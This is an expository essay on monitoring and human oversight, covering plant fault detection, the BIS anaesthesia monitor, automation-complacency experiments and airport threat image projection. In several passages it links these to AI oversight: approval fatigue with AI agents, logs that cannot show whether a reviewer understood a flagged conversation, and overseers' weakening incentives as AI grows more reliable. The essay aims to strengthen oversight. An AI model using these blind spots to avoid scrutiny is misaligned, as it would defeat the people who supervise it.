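It does not fully solve the three-sensor example, where all three readings tie. Changing the third reading to 0 would reduce Q from 9 to 0, but so would changing either one of the others to −4.5. One broken relation can't show which of its three readings is wrong, just as a single water balance could not distinguish a leak from a stuck level sensor.

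In the same example, an operator who looked directly at the sensors would see one of them nine standard deviations from its average. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, tested how often this works. With faults in two of six sensors at once, the usual contributions to Q identified the right pair at most 7 percent of the time. Picking the sensors furthest from their own averages was more accurate than any of the three kinds of contribution plot they tried. Contribution plots did better only for small errors in a single sensor.

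Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend using the combined charts to detect a problem and the individual sensors to locate it, unless engineers know what each axis means physically. Westerhuis and colleagues also advise showing operators the recent trend of any suspect sensor next to its normal trend. Operators can then see whether the readings are too high or too low and whether they jumped or drifted, which the squared values in the combined charts don't show.

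Newer detectors still have this problem. Ammar Khodja and colleagues trained a neural network on the Tennessee Eastman data that learns how much weight to give each sensor when reconstructing another. They compared the weights with 22 pairs of sensors that are connected through the plant's equipment or controllers, and no setting they tried recovered all the pairs. The network detected faults well, but its weights were not a sound basis for explaining them. Researchers often use such weights to infer how a plant's parts are connected.

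Language models can help interpret the charts. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) passed PCA statistics and sensor contributions to AI agents running a simulated acetone plant. At the first alarm, a simple scoring rule ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. Twenty scenarios are too few to distinguish GPT-5 nano from the rule, but GPT-5 mini's result suggests that the alarm data contain more diagnostic information than the rule extracts.

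### What the model has learned to treat as normal

Q measures how unusual a set of readings is, which can differ greatly from how dangerous it is. A drifting thermometer may push Q far above its limit while the plant runs well. A new raw material that improves the product could do the same. Yet the overheated tank in the earlier example had a Q of zero. Someone still has to find out what has changed and whether it matters.

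Both numbers also depend on the records used to train the model. MacGregor and Kourti advise using only periods when the plant performed well and leaving out any event that engineers would want to detect later. If a valve leaked throughout the training period, the model will treat the leak as normal. If the records cover only the summer, the first cold week may set off false alarms.

Adding more kinds of normal operation to a monitor's data can also hide faults that fall between them. A plant might spend half its time pumping 50 litres a minute for one product and the other half pumping 90 for another. The average is 70 and the standard deviation is about 20. A pump that delivers 70 because of a blockage would be scored as perfectly normal, although the plant never normally runs at that rate. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*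 (2026) studies this kind of blind spot on the Tennessee Eastman process, where one operating mode makes two products in equal amounts and another makes them in a ratio of 90 to 10. Ammar Khodja and colleagues propose a separate, tighter boundary for each operating condition and a model of the normal transitions between them.

The flat surface that PCA fits can be too simple. MacGregor and Kourti thought it was usually adequate for a plant running near one operating point. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) tested a harder case by monitoring ten copies of the Tennessee Eastman plant together, with a fault in only one of them. PCA detected none of the faults, while methods that allowed for curved relations detected some.

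Plants also change legitimately as catalysts age and engineers replace equipment, so a fixed model gradually goes out of date. One remedy is to keep retraining it on recent data, but this can hide a slow fault. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a week and the software recalculates its average from the previous four weekly readings, the latest reading will be only 0.25 standard deviations above that average. After a year the sensor is off by 5.2 standard deviations, and the chart still looks normal. A fixed model would have shown a deviation of 3 standard deviations after 30 weeks. Keeping the original model as a second reference would preserve that evidence, although engineers would have to decide which of the accumulated changes were legitimate.

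A chart cannot detect changes in a quantity that affects no sensor, whatever its axes or training data. *Dynamic fault detection and diagnosis for alkaline water electrolyzer* (2024) treats a fault as detectable only if it affects the measurements. Corrosion can thin the wall of a pipe for years without changing the flow, pressure or temperature inside it. T² and Q stay within their limits until the pipe begins to leak, so engineers have to measure the thickness of the wall.

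## A single number for depth of anaesthesia

No instrument measures consciousness directly, so anaesthetists judge from indirect signs whether a patient is still unconscious during surgery. Heart rate and blood pressure are unreliable guides. Many patients also receive a muscle relaxant, which paralyses them so that surgeons can work, and they can't move or speak if they wake up. In 1996 US regulators cleared a monitor that reduces the brain's electrical activity to a single number, the bispectral index (BIS). Researchers have since tested the monitor in trials with thousands of patients, and some have tested it on themselves while paralysed and awake.

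They worry most about awareness, which means waking during an operation and remembering it afterwards. It affects one or two in every 1,000 surgical patients, and up to one in 100 of those at high risk, such as people whose hearts are too weak for a full dose of anaesthetic. Patients have described hearing the saw cut through their breastbone and trying but failing to move. Some later develop post-traumatic stress disorder.

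### From brain waves to a number

Electrodes on the forehead record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). In an awake person, the EEG consists mostly of fast, shallow waves. Most anaesthetics replace these with slower, taller ones, and a very large dose makes the trace go flat for seconds at a time. The monitor converts the EEG into a number between 0 (no detectable activity) and 100 (fully awake), and clinicians aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. According to *Processed EEG for personalized dosing of anesthetics during general anesthesia*, a review in German, the number is based on the previous 60 seconds of EEG, so a sudden change in the patient takes time to show up fully.

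The manufacturer, Aspect Medical Systems, never published the complete formula. *Accuracy of Combined EEG Parameters in Prediction the Depth of Anesthesia* gives the outline that researchers long accepted. The software removes interference and then measures three things: how much of the time the trace is flat, how strong the faster waves are relative to the slower ones, and how closely waves of different speeds are synchronised. It weights these measurements and combines them into a number from 0 to 100. The measure of synchrony comes from bispectral analysis, which gave the index its name.

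Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, tried to infer the missing parts from the records of 5,427 patients. Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, worked more directly, using machine code extracted from a dismantled monitor. Connor ran the code on EEGs from 12 patients, watched what each part did, and rewrote it in a readable form. The new version's output was almost identical to the monitor's, with a correlation of 0.997.

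Connor found that the most important parts of the calculation rely on the low-gamma band, which covers fast waves of very roughly 30 to 50 cycles a second. Anaesthetists had used the score for 26 years, but it did not appear to depend at all on bispectral analysis, the calculation it is named after.

### Three trials

The first large trial, B-Aware, took place mainly in Australia and included 2,463 adults at high risk of awareness, all due to receive muscle relaxants. Anaesthetists adjusted the drugs to keep the index between 40 and 60 in one group, and used their usual methods with the monitor off in the other. Interviewers who did not know each patient's group asked about memories of the operation a few hours afterwards, the next day and after 30 days. Two patients who remembered nothing at the first two interviews reported awareness at the third.

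Two later trials, B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, also recruited high-risk patients but gave the comparison group an alarm that sounded when the patient exhaled too little anaesthetic gas. The table shows the confirmed cases of awareness among the patients each trial assessed.

| Trial | Comparison group | Aware with BIS | Aware in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware (2004) | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 |
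| B-Unaware (2008) | Exhaled-gas alarm | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL (2011) | Exhaled-gas alarm | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |

B-Aware found 82 percent fewer cases of awareness with BIS. At $16 per operation, preventing one case would cost about $2,200. But the result is based on only 13 cases, and with one more in the BIS group it would have narrowly missed statistical significance. When the investigators also counted possible awareness, such as vivid dreams or memories patients could not date, the totals were 22 with BIS and 27 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

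The two B-Aware patients who woke despite the monitor show different kinds of failure. During one operation the index stood at 79 to 82, far above the target, and the anaesthetist should have stopped until the patient was unconscious again. Most anaesthetists in the trial had left the monitor's alarm off, so they had to notice a high reading themselves. In the other operation the index stood at 55 to 59, within the recommended range, when the patient heard the saw and heard somebody ask whether she had had enough anaesthetic. Even an anaesthetist watching the index closely would have seen no warning.

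*Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index* (Avidan, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) reports B-Unaware, the second trial in the table. The index rose above 60 in only one of the trial's four definite cases of awareness, while the gas concentration fell below its lower limit in three. Four cases are too few to show which reading is better, but they show that a patient can be aware while the index is in its target range. The monitor also ran, hidden from the anaesthetists, in the group with the gas alarm. *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where the trial took place, reports that the index was in the supposedly safe range for the patients in that group who woke.

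### Routine care or a gas alarm

When a patient breathes an anaesthetic gas, a sensor in the breathing tube can measure its concentration at the end of each breath, which roughly tracks the concentration in the brain. Anaesthetists express the measured concentration as a multiple of the concentration at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon makes a cut. B-Unaware aimed for 0.7 to 1.3 times that level. The reading doesn't measure how a particular patient's brain is responding, but it would reveal an empty gas supply or a dial that someone had turned down and forgotten.

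Alex Evers, who worked on B-Unaware, told WashU that the earlier trial, B-Aware, was "like having a control group that got no treatment". B-Aware compared a new display with anaesthetists' ordinary practice, while B-Unaware compared it with another simple display, using a measurement that many operating theatres already make. The average gas concentration was almost the same in both B-Unaware groups, so following the index did not lead anaesthetists to give noticeably more or less gas.

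The manufacturer objected that this comparison was unrealistic. Its medical director, Scott Kelley, said in The Gray Sheet's *Anesthesia awareness* that anaesthetists do not routinely work to a set minimum of gas with an audible alarm. He added that such a protocol would be expected to keep awareness low. In the same article, Avidan and colleagues warned that relying on BIS could give "a false sense of security".

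Kelley's objection is compatible with both results. BIS may reduce awareness compared with routine care, and a gas alarm may reduce it just as much. A hospital that can't or won't introduce the alarm has a reason to buy the monitor, while one that can has a cheaper option.

The company also questioned whether B-Unaware was large enough. Kelley, Manberg and Sigl (2008), in *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index*, a letter with the same title as the trial report, calculated that the trial had an 80 percent chance of missing a 50 percent difference between the two methods. The trial's confidence interval supports their criticism, since it allowed for a difference of more than 5 cases per 1,000 patients in either direction, when the rate in each group was only about 2 per 1,000. BAG-RECALL was three times as large and still found no advantage for BIS. It recorded two cases with the gas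 alarm and seven with BIS, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Cochrane's *Bispectral index (BIS) for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery*, a 2019 review of 52 studies, compared BIS separately with clinical signs, such as heart rate, and with exhaled gas. BIS reduced awareness from about 9 cases per 1,000 patients to 3 when compared with clinical signs. In the comparison with exhaled gas, which included 26,572 patients, each group had about 1 case per 1,000. Cochrane considered both findings low certainty. Only 5 of the 27 studies in the first comparison recorded any awareness, and two large trials dominated the result. The anaesthetists always knew whether they had a BIS reading, which may have changed how they worked.

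A more recent review is less favourable to BIS, even when compared with conventional monitoring. Gu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness Assessment of Bispectral Index Monitoring Compared with Conventional Monitoring*, estimated that awareness was 37 percent less common with BIS, but the confidence interval ran from 74 percent less common to 53 percent more common. Some of the disagreement is probably statistical, because Gu and colleagues used a method that allows the true effect to vary between trials, and Cochrane's estimate also weakened when its reviewers tried such a method. Gu and colleagues also found that patients monitored with BIS opened their eyes about a minute sooner and left the recovery room about seven minutes earlier. The number may therefore help anaesthetists avoid giving too much anaesthetic, whatever its effect on awareness.

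The gas alarm isn't always an alternative. More than 40 percent of the B-Aware patients received their anaesthetic entirely through a drip, so there was no exhaled anaesthetic gas for a sensor to measure. For such patients, the realistic alternatives are clinical signs and checks on the pump that delivers the drug.

Developers of AI dashboards also have to choose what to compare them with. Overseers might catch many more failures with a dashboard than with no monitoring, yet do no better than they would with a simple alert whenever an agent opens a file outside its assigned folder.

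### Awake and paralysed

The most direct test of the monitor was to paralyse people without giving them any anaesthetic. Messner, Beese and colleagues (2003) did this in *The bispectral index declines during neuromuscular block in fully awake persons*, giving three volunteers muscle relaxants and no other drugs. According to the newsletter article *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, the volunteers were members of the research team. Their readings started at 96 or 97 and fell to lows that ranged from 9 to 64. A reading of 9 would normally suggest almost no brain activity, yet the volunteers were fully conscious.

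The earlier experiment left room for doubt because it had only three volunteers and used an early version of the software. Peter Schuller and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia, using two relaxants and two versions of the monitor then in clinical use. An inflated cuff kept the relaxant out of one forearm, so the volunteers could still signal with that hand. After each injection the index dropped to around 80, then fell sharply again several minutes later. It went as low as 44 on one monitor and 47 on the other, and for some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes. It returned to its starting level only after the volunteers could move again.

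Those were the extremes. A companion article, *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, gives median readings of 66 after one relaxant and 73 after the other. An anaesthetist who saw 73 during an operation would have good reason to give more anaesthetic. So for many of the volunteers, the monitor would have raised some concern while greatly understating how awake they were.

Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery later played the same EEG recordings into a competing monitor (*Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, 2023). One of its two indices fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. They played each recording 30 times, and the monitor did not always produce the same result. By reusing the recordings, they could test another display on a rare and frightening condition without paralysing anyone again.

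### How muscles affect the index

Electrodes on the forehead pick up electrical activity from the muscles of the face and scalp as well as from the brain. Much of the muscle activity is fast and overlaps with the low-gamma waves that Connor found so important to the index. In an awake person, brain and muscle activity both raise the index. A muscle relaxant removes the muscle activity, so the index falls even though the person is just as conscious as before.

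Messner's and Schuller's groups concluded that the monitor needs muscle activity to detect that someone is awake. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* disputes this, pointing out that the formula Connor recovered does not seem designed to use muscle activity. But muscle activity that reaches the electrodes in the same frequency band as the brain waves can raise the score whether or not the designers intended it to.

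Tests on anaesthetised people would not have revealed the problem, so researchers had to create it deliberately. In one experiment, the drug propofol lowered volunteers' average index from 95 to 40 and cut the strength of their facial muscle activity a hundredfold. Adding a muscle relaxant then changed neither measurement, because there was little muscle activity left to remove. The monitor therefore gives consistent readings when a relaxant is added to adequate anaesthesia, but it can fail when the anaesthetic runs out while the relaxant is still working.

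*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* also defends BIS more broadly, citing at least six clinical trials in which monitoring reduced awareness, none of which excluded muscle relaxants, and noting that patients rarely wake with a reading below 60. This is good evidence that the number often separates conscious from unconscious patients under surgical conditions. It is weaker evidence about patients who are fully awake and deeply paralysed, because the trials contained so few cases of awareness of any kind. The article proposes a new trial, with and without monitoring, in which patients' muscles are deeply relaxed throughout anaesthesia. Such operations have become common because doctors can now reverse deep paralysis quickly.

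### When the number is too high

Ketamine causes the opposite error. Unlike most anaesthetics, it can increase fast activity in the EEG, so the index may rise while the patient remains unconscious. An anaesthetist who followed the number alone would give more anaesthetic to someone who already had enough. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* lists this among the faults that doctors had to discover through experience because they could not inspect the formula.

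The anaesthetist needs context to interpret even a correct reading. A sleeping person and an anaesthetised patient can both have an index of 60, but only the sleeper would reliably wake if cut with a scalpel. The index doesn't include which drugs the patient has received, but the anaesthetist knows this.

### Showing the brain signal as well

Many monitors can show the EEG trace itself or a spectrogram, a coloured chart of how strong the slow and fast waves are over time. The BIS monitor used to require a two-sided sensor to show the spectrogram, but it can now do so with the standard sensor too.

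The awake-volunteer experiments give the best reason to look at the trace. Schuller's group also recorded a conventional 22-channel EEG while the index was falling. The EEG did not change, apart from the loss of muscle interference and eye movements. It still contained the evidence that the volunteers were awake, but the calculation lost that evidence in producing the index.

A busy anaesthetist might not spot that evidence. *Accuracy of Combined EEG Parameters in Prediction the Depth of Anesthesia* describes interpreting an EEG as difficult and highly skilled work, which was one reason for creating an index. The three large trials tested protocols based on the index, so they can't show how much awareness the trace would prevent. The trace would be most useful as a drill-down when the index conflicts with something else the anaesthetist knows. For example, if the index drops just after a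 dose of relaxant and nobody has increased the anaesthetic, the trace may show that brain activity has not changed.

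## Laboratory experiments on watching reliable automation

One patient in the B-Aware trial woke while the monitor showed a number far above its target, but the operation continued. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied misses like this by asking people to supervise automation that they know will sometimes fail. The psychologists want to know why people don't notice these failures, which are visible on the display.

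### A flight simulator with an automated engine monitor

The best-known experiments come from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people across two experiments ran a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four engine gauges for a pointer that had moved away from the centre of its scale. A computer did most of the gauge monitoring for them.

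*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 participants, describes the set-up. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. If the computer caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. If the computer missed it, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key, while a green light marked "OK" stayed on above the gauges. Like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, the green light depended on what the control system had registered, not on the state of the machine.

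For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

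Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand. The difference between them was not yet statistically significant in the first ten minutes with the computer, but then it grew. People with the varying computer were soon catching more than 80 percent of the failures it missed, while those with the constant computer caught only about a third. Whether the constant computer was good or mediocre made no significant difference.

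On average the computer caught 23 of every 32 malfunctions in both groups, which left nine for the person. At these rates the person would catch about three of the nine with the constant computer and seven with the varying one, so the combined totals would be about 26 and 30, a difference due entirely to the people watching.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automation and changed nothing else, so participants had to handle every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

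The second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. The effect therefore seems to require competing work. This may explain why a 1989 test for complacency in simulated air traffic control found none.

### How well the result has held up

A later replication at the University of Toronto used 24 new participants and an eye tracker. As before, people whose computer caught a constant 14 of 16 malfunctions did badly. But those whose computer caught a constant 9 of 16 did about as well as those whose computer caught a varying number. The groups had only six people each, too few to show why the two experiments differed. In both experiments, people detected malfunctions poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and fairly high, which is the case that matters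 most for AI.

When the Toronto researchers looked only at blocks in which the computer caught 14 of 16, people for whom this level was temporary caught more failures than people for whom it never changed. This comparison tested whether the constant group did worse simply because it had too few failures to find, since people also miss rare targets in visual searches that involve no automation.

In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each watched several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable. The displays' reliability hardly affected people's ability to catch failures, but a heavier workload reduced it. People also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least give a person something to look at.

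All these systems failed far more often than most real automation. Even the more reliable computer in Parasuraman's simulation left one failure every five minutes for the person to catch. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the problem to persist with automation that was 99 percent reliable or better, but their experiment did not test this.

### What helped and what didn't

Molloy and Parasuraman partly tested this in 1996 by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the people who were also doing other tasks noticed the failure. They were less likely to notice it if it happened in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

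In the original simulation, the gauges were off to one side and the joystick task was in the middle of the screen. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman swapped them in a 1997 experiment with 12 people, and those with constant automation still monitored it poorly. The experiment was small, but it does not support the idea that a more prominent display solves the problem.

Handing the task back to the person worked better. In another 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave some participants full control of the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three sessions, then returned the task to the computer. A comparison group kept the automation throughout. All the groups had detected few of the automation's failures before the handover, but those who took a turn detected significantly more afterwards. Handing the task back only to people who had been monitoring badly also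 worked.

Switching control back and forth might itself harm performance, if people lose track of a task while a computer does it. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this by automating one of three tasks for ten minutes and then returning it to the person, four times. People performed about as well after getting the task back as they had before. But when asked to report the computer's occasional lapses, they reported half of them on the joystick task and only a quarter on the fuel task.

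Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants to manage a simulated process with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants saw the software give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers then recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a recommendation.

People who had seen the software fail checked significantly more of the relevant readings, though still not always enough. When the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Many people checked too little without any bad result, so an organisation that looks only at outcomes will miss the problem.

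In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which affects experts as well as novices. They also doubted that training or instructions could prevent automation bias. Practising with software that works gives people more reasons to trust it. Bahner's result suggests that letting them see a failure in training, which gives them a reason to check, can reduce the problem without removing it.

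### Looking without taking it in

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. People with several tasks have limited attention, so if automation appears to be handling one task, they give more attention to the others. How much attention they shift depends on their attitude to automation, how reliable and consistent the system has been, and how much else they have to do.

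Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one can seem safer. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes this pattern among railway workers near Doncaster in 2015. They had walked back along a line in the morning with trains still running, and nothing had happened. They assumed it would be safe again after lunch, and a train narrowly missed them.

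People can also look at the right place without paying attention to what is there. In some experiments with diagnostic software, people opened readings that contradicted the software's recommendation but followed the recommendation anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey compared this to "looking but not seeing", in which a driver looks towards a motorcycle but still pulls out in front of it. Such lapses would also help to explain why moving the gauges to the centre of the screen didn't work.

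This makes it harder to judge human oversight from activity logs. If a log shows that an overseer opened a flagged conversation for 40 seconds, the conversation was probably on their screen for that long, but the log can't show whether they understood what was wrong with it. Asking them a follow-up question about the conversation might.

### How often should someone look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't watch any of them all the time, and it is sensible to check less often on those that seldom fail. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they warned that calling such behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

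The timing in Parasuraman's simulation makes this a serious objection. An uncorrected failure stayed on a gauge for ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds, and read them perfectly each time, would catch one failure in three, which is about what the constant group achieved.

Whether looking every 30 seconds is often enough depends on what else the person could be doing. With the better computer, the two failures in each block were visible for at most 20 seconds out of 600, so a glance at a random moment had at most a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. With the worse computer there were seven failures, and the chance was about 1 in 9. Suppose each glance loses the person one point on the joystick task. Glancing is then worthwhile only if catching a failure is worth more than 30 points with the better computer, or about nine with the worse one. The experimenters asked participants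 to concentrate on the other tasks and never told them how serious a missed failure would be.

If a failure is worth more than 30 points, though, the best policy is the same for both computers, because a glance every ten seconds catches every failure and further glances add nothing. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a fuller model of this kind of flight simulation, in which the optimal strategy also doesn't depend on the automation's reliability. When fitted to experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were gradually becoming complacent.

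The Toronto eye-tracking data are similarly mixed. People with the constant, more reliable computer went longer between looks at the gauges, and people who went longer between looks tended to catch fewer failures, which supports the complacency account. But the gap between the groups grew only for the first half-hour and then narrowed. People with the more reliable computer also didn't report trusting it more, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference.

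To attribute a miss to complacency, a researcher needs a record of when the person looked at the display and a standard for how often they should have looked, as well as a detection rate. The standard depends on how frequent, long-lasting and serious the failures are and on how important the person's other tasks are. If the person met the standard and the failure fell between two looks, either the job was too big for one person or the failure was visible too briefly. If they looked much less often than the standard required, complacency is a fair description. If they were looking at the failure when they missed it, changing how often they look won't help.

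Bahner's experiment comes closest to meeting this test. Each diagnosis had a definite set of readings needed to verify it, so the researchers could count the readings people skipped. This answers Moray and Inagaki's objection for this kind of task, but less so for the gauges, where nobody had specified how much a miss mattered. The 2019 experiment gives their side some support, because its eye-tracking data show that people divided their attention about equally between the displays instead of neglecting the most reliable one.

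### Overseeing an AI that is usually right

HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* summarises a field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, reported in a 2022 working paper. In it, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had an AI with an accuracy of about 99, 85 or 75 percent. The recruiters knew which kind they had.

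Recruiters with the 75 percent accurate AI outperformed those with the 85 percent accurate AI. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically. Over 100 decisions, a recruiter who always followed the better AI would make 15 mistakes, so a recruiter with the weaker one would have to correct more than 10 of its 25 mistakes, without changing any of its right answers, to do better.

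This doesn't mean that worse AI is generally better, and Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend it. The recruiters knew how to read a résumé, so they could improve on the AI's recommendations when they paid attention. With a worse AI, an overseer who can't judge the work independently would just pass on more errors. The recruiters also knew their AI's quality from the start, whereas participants in the flight simulation had to work it out. Dell'Acqua suggests changes closer to display design, such as marking borderline cases as uncertain or asking people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation.

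Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the older research to AI agents, which often ask a user's permission before acting. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users, including programmers supervising coding agents, keep granting permission but stop closely checking what they approve. They propose remedies that include deliberate pauses at important moments and rotating overseers between jobs. They did not test these remedies in this position paper, but the experiment that gave people ten minutes of manual control is some evidence for the general approach.

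Even overseers who can stay alert may have little incentive to do so. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a theoretical model by two of the business school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant when checking an AI rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

A simple contract shows how this can happen. Suppose checking a document takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, and a careful check always finds an error. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, but withholds payment for a document if an error gets through. When one document in ten has an error, a reviewer who skips the check loses the payment one time in ten, so the payment must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. When one in 100 has an error, the payment must be at least $100, because a reviewer who skips the check is only a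 tenth as likely to be caught. Other contracts, such as a bonus for each error found, would give different figures.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company might rationally delay using a better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or drop human oversight and accept occasional failures. Their conclusion comes from a theoretical model of incentives, and Wharton's summary gives no measurements from real workplaces. The incentive and attention accounts also suggest different remedies. If people miss errors because they aren't paid enough to check, a raise could help, but it would do much less for someone who looks at an error and fails to notice it.

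In their model, AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is also preferable to AI that is equally reliable at everything. If an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 documents and they could be anywhere, the reviewer has to check all 1,000 to be sure of finding them. But if all ten are in the 50 documents in Portuguese, and the reviewer knows that the AI struggles with Portuguese, 50 checks are enough, and one in five will find an error.

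## Airport X-ray screening and planted test images

A reviewer who knows that one document in five has an error will probably catch a larger share of the errors than one who expects an error in every hundred. Psychologists have found that people miss more of what they are looking for, as a share of the total, when it is rare, even if each example is no harder to see. They call this the prevalence effect. It is a particular worry at airports, where almost no bags contain a gun or a bomb. Many airports therefore use software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

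### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, gives an example from one of Wolfe's talks. If 20 bags with weapons are in a stack of 40, a typical searcher misses about four of them, compared with eight or nine if the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000.

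Professionals are also prone to the effect. Wolfe and other colleagues later found it in newly trained US airport screeners. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested breast cancer specialists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary of the study. Radiologists who later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, with no extra information about them, missed a much smaller share.

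### Haste or a higher threshold

One explanation is that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row start pressing the button too fast. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
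|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without corrections, the miss rate tripled as tools became rare, but the differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant once corrections were included. Many people had apparently seen the tool just as they pressed the wrong key.

The rival explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target. Suppose a dark shape is nine times as likely to appear in a bag with a gun as in a bag without one. If half of all bags contain guns, a bag showing the shape has a 90 percent chance of containing one. If only one bag in 100 contains a gun, the chance is about 8 percent. A searcher who lets the shape pass when guns are that rare will usually be right, but at an airport even an 8 percent chance of a gun justifies opening the bag.

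An experiment with very common targets favours this account. According to its abstract, quoted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010), people raised more false alarms when 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target. The haste account predicts that they would also give their frequent "yes" answers faster, but they did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) also reports that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in more difficult searches.

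Haste probably explains many misses in quick, easy searches, but it doesn't explain the radiologists' misses well. Fleck and Mitroff themselves noted that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and were unlikely to be making hasty errors. People may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, describes evidence that they look at fewer objects, and Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, still cites both a higher threshold for reporting a target and a shorter search.

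Which remedy works depends on why the screener missed the gun. An "undo" button helps a screener who pressed the wrong key, but not one who never looked at the gun or who mistook it for a hairdryer.

### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection, or TIP, inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray screening so that weapons seem less rare. The idea predates airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reports on the US aviation agency's plans to introduce the system at checkpoints.

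*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) describes how threat image projection worked at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 X-ray images each, showing bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items from several angles. Screeners logged in at an X-ray machine under their own IDs. The software picked about 3% of bags at random and added a stored image to each bag's X-ray at a random position.

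The screeners knew that the system was testing them, but not on which bags. If they saw something suspicious, they pressed a button and found out immediately whether it was a planted test image. If it was, they had to examine the bag again with the image removed, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If the item was not a test image, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives.

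The software logs each planted image as a hit or a miss. Airports often total these results every six months, and under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training. Each planted image has a known right answer, so the results show whether screeners found it, which a record of how long they looked at the screen would not.

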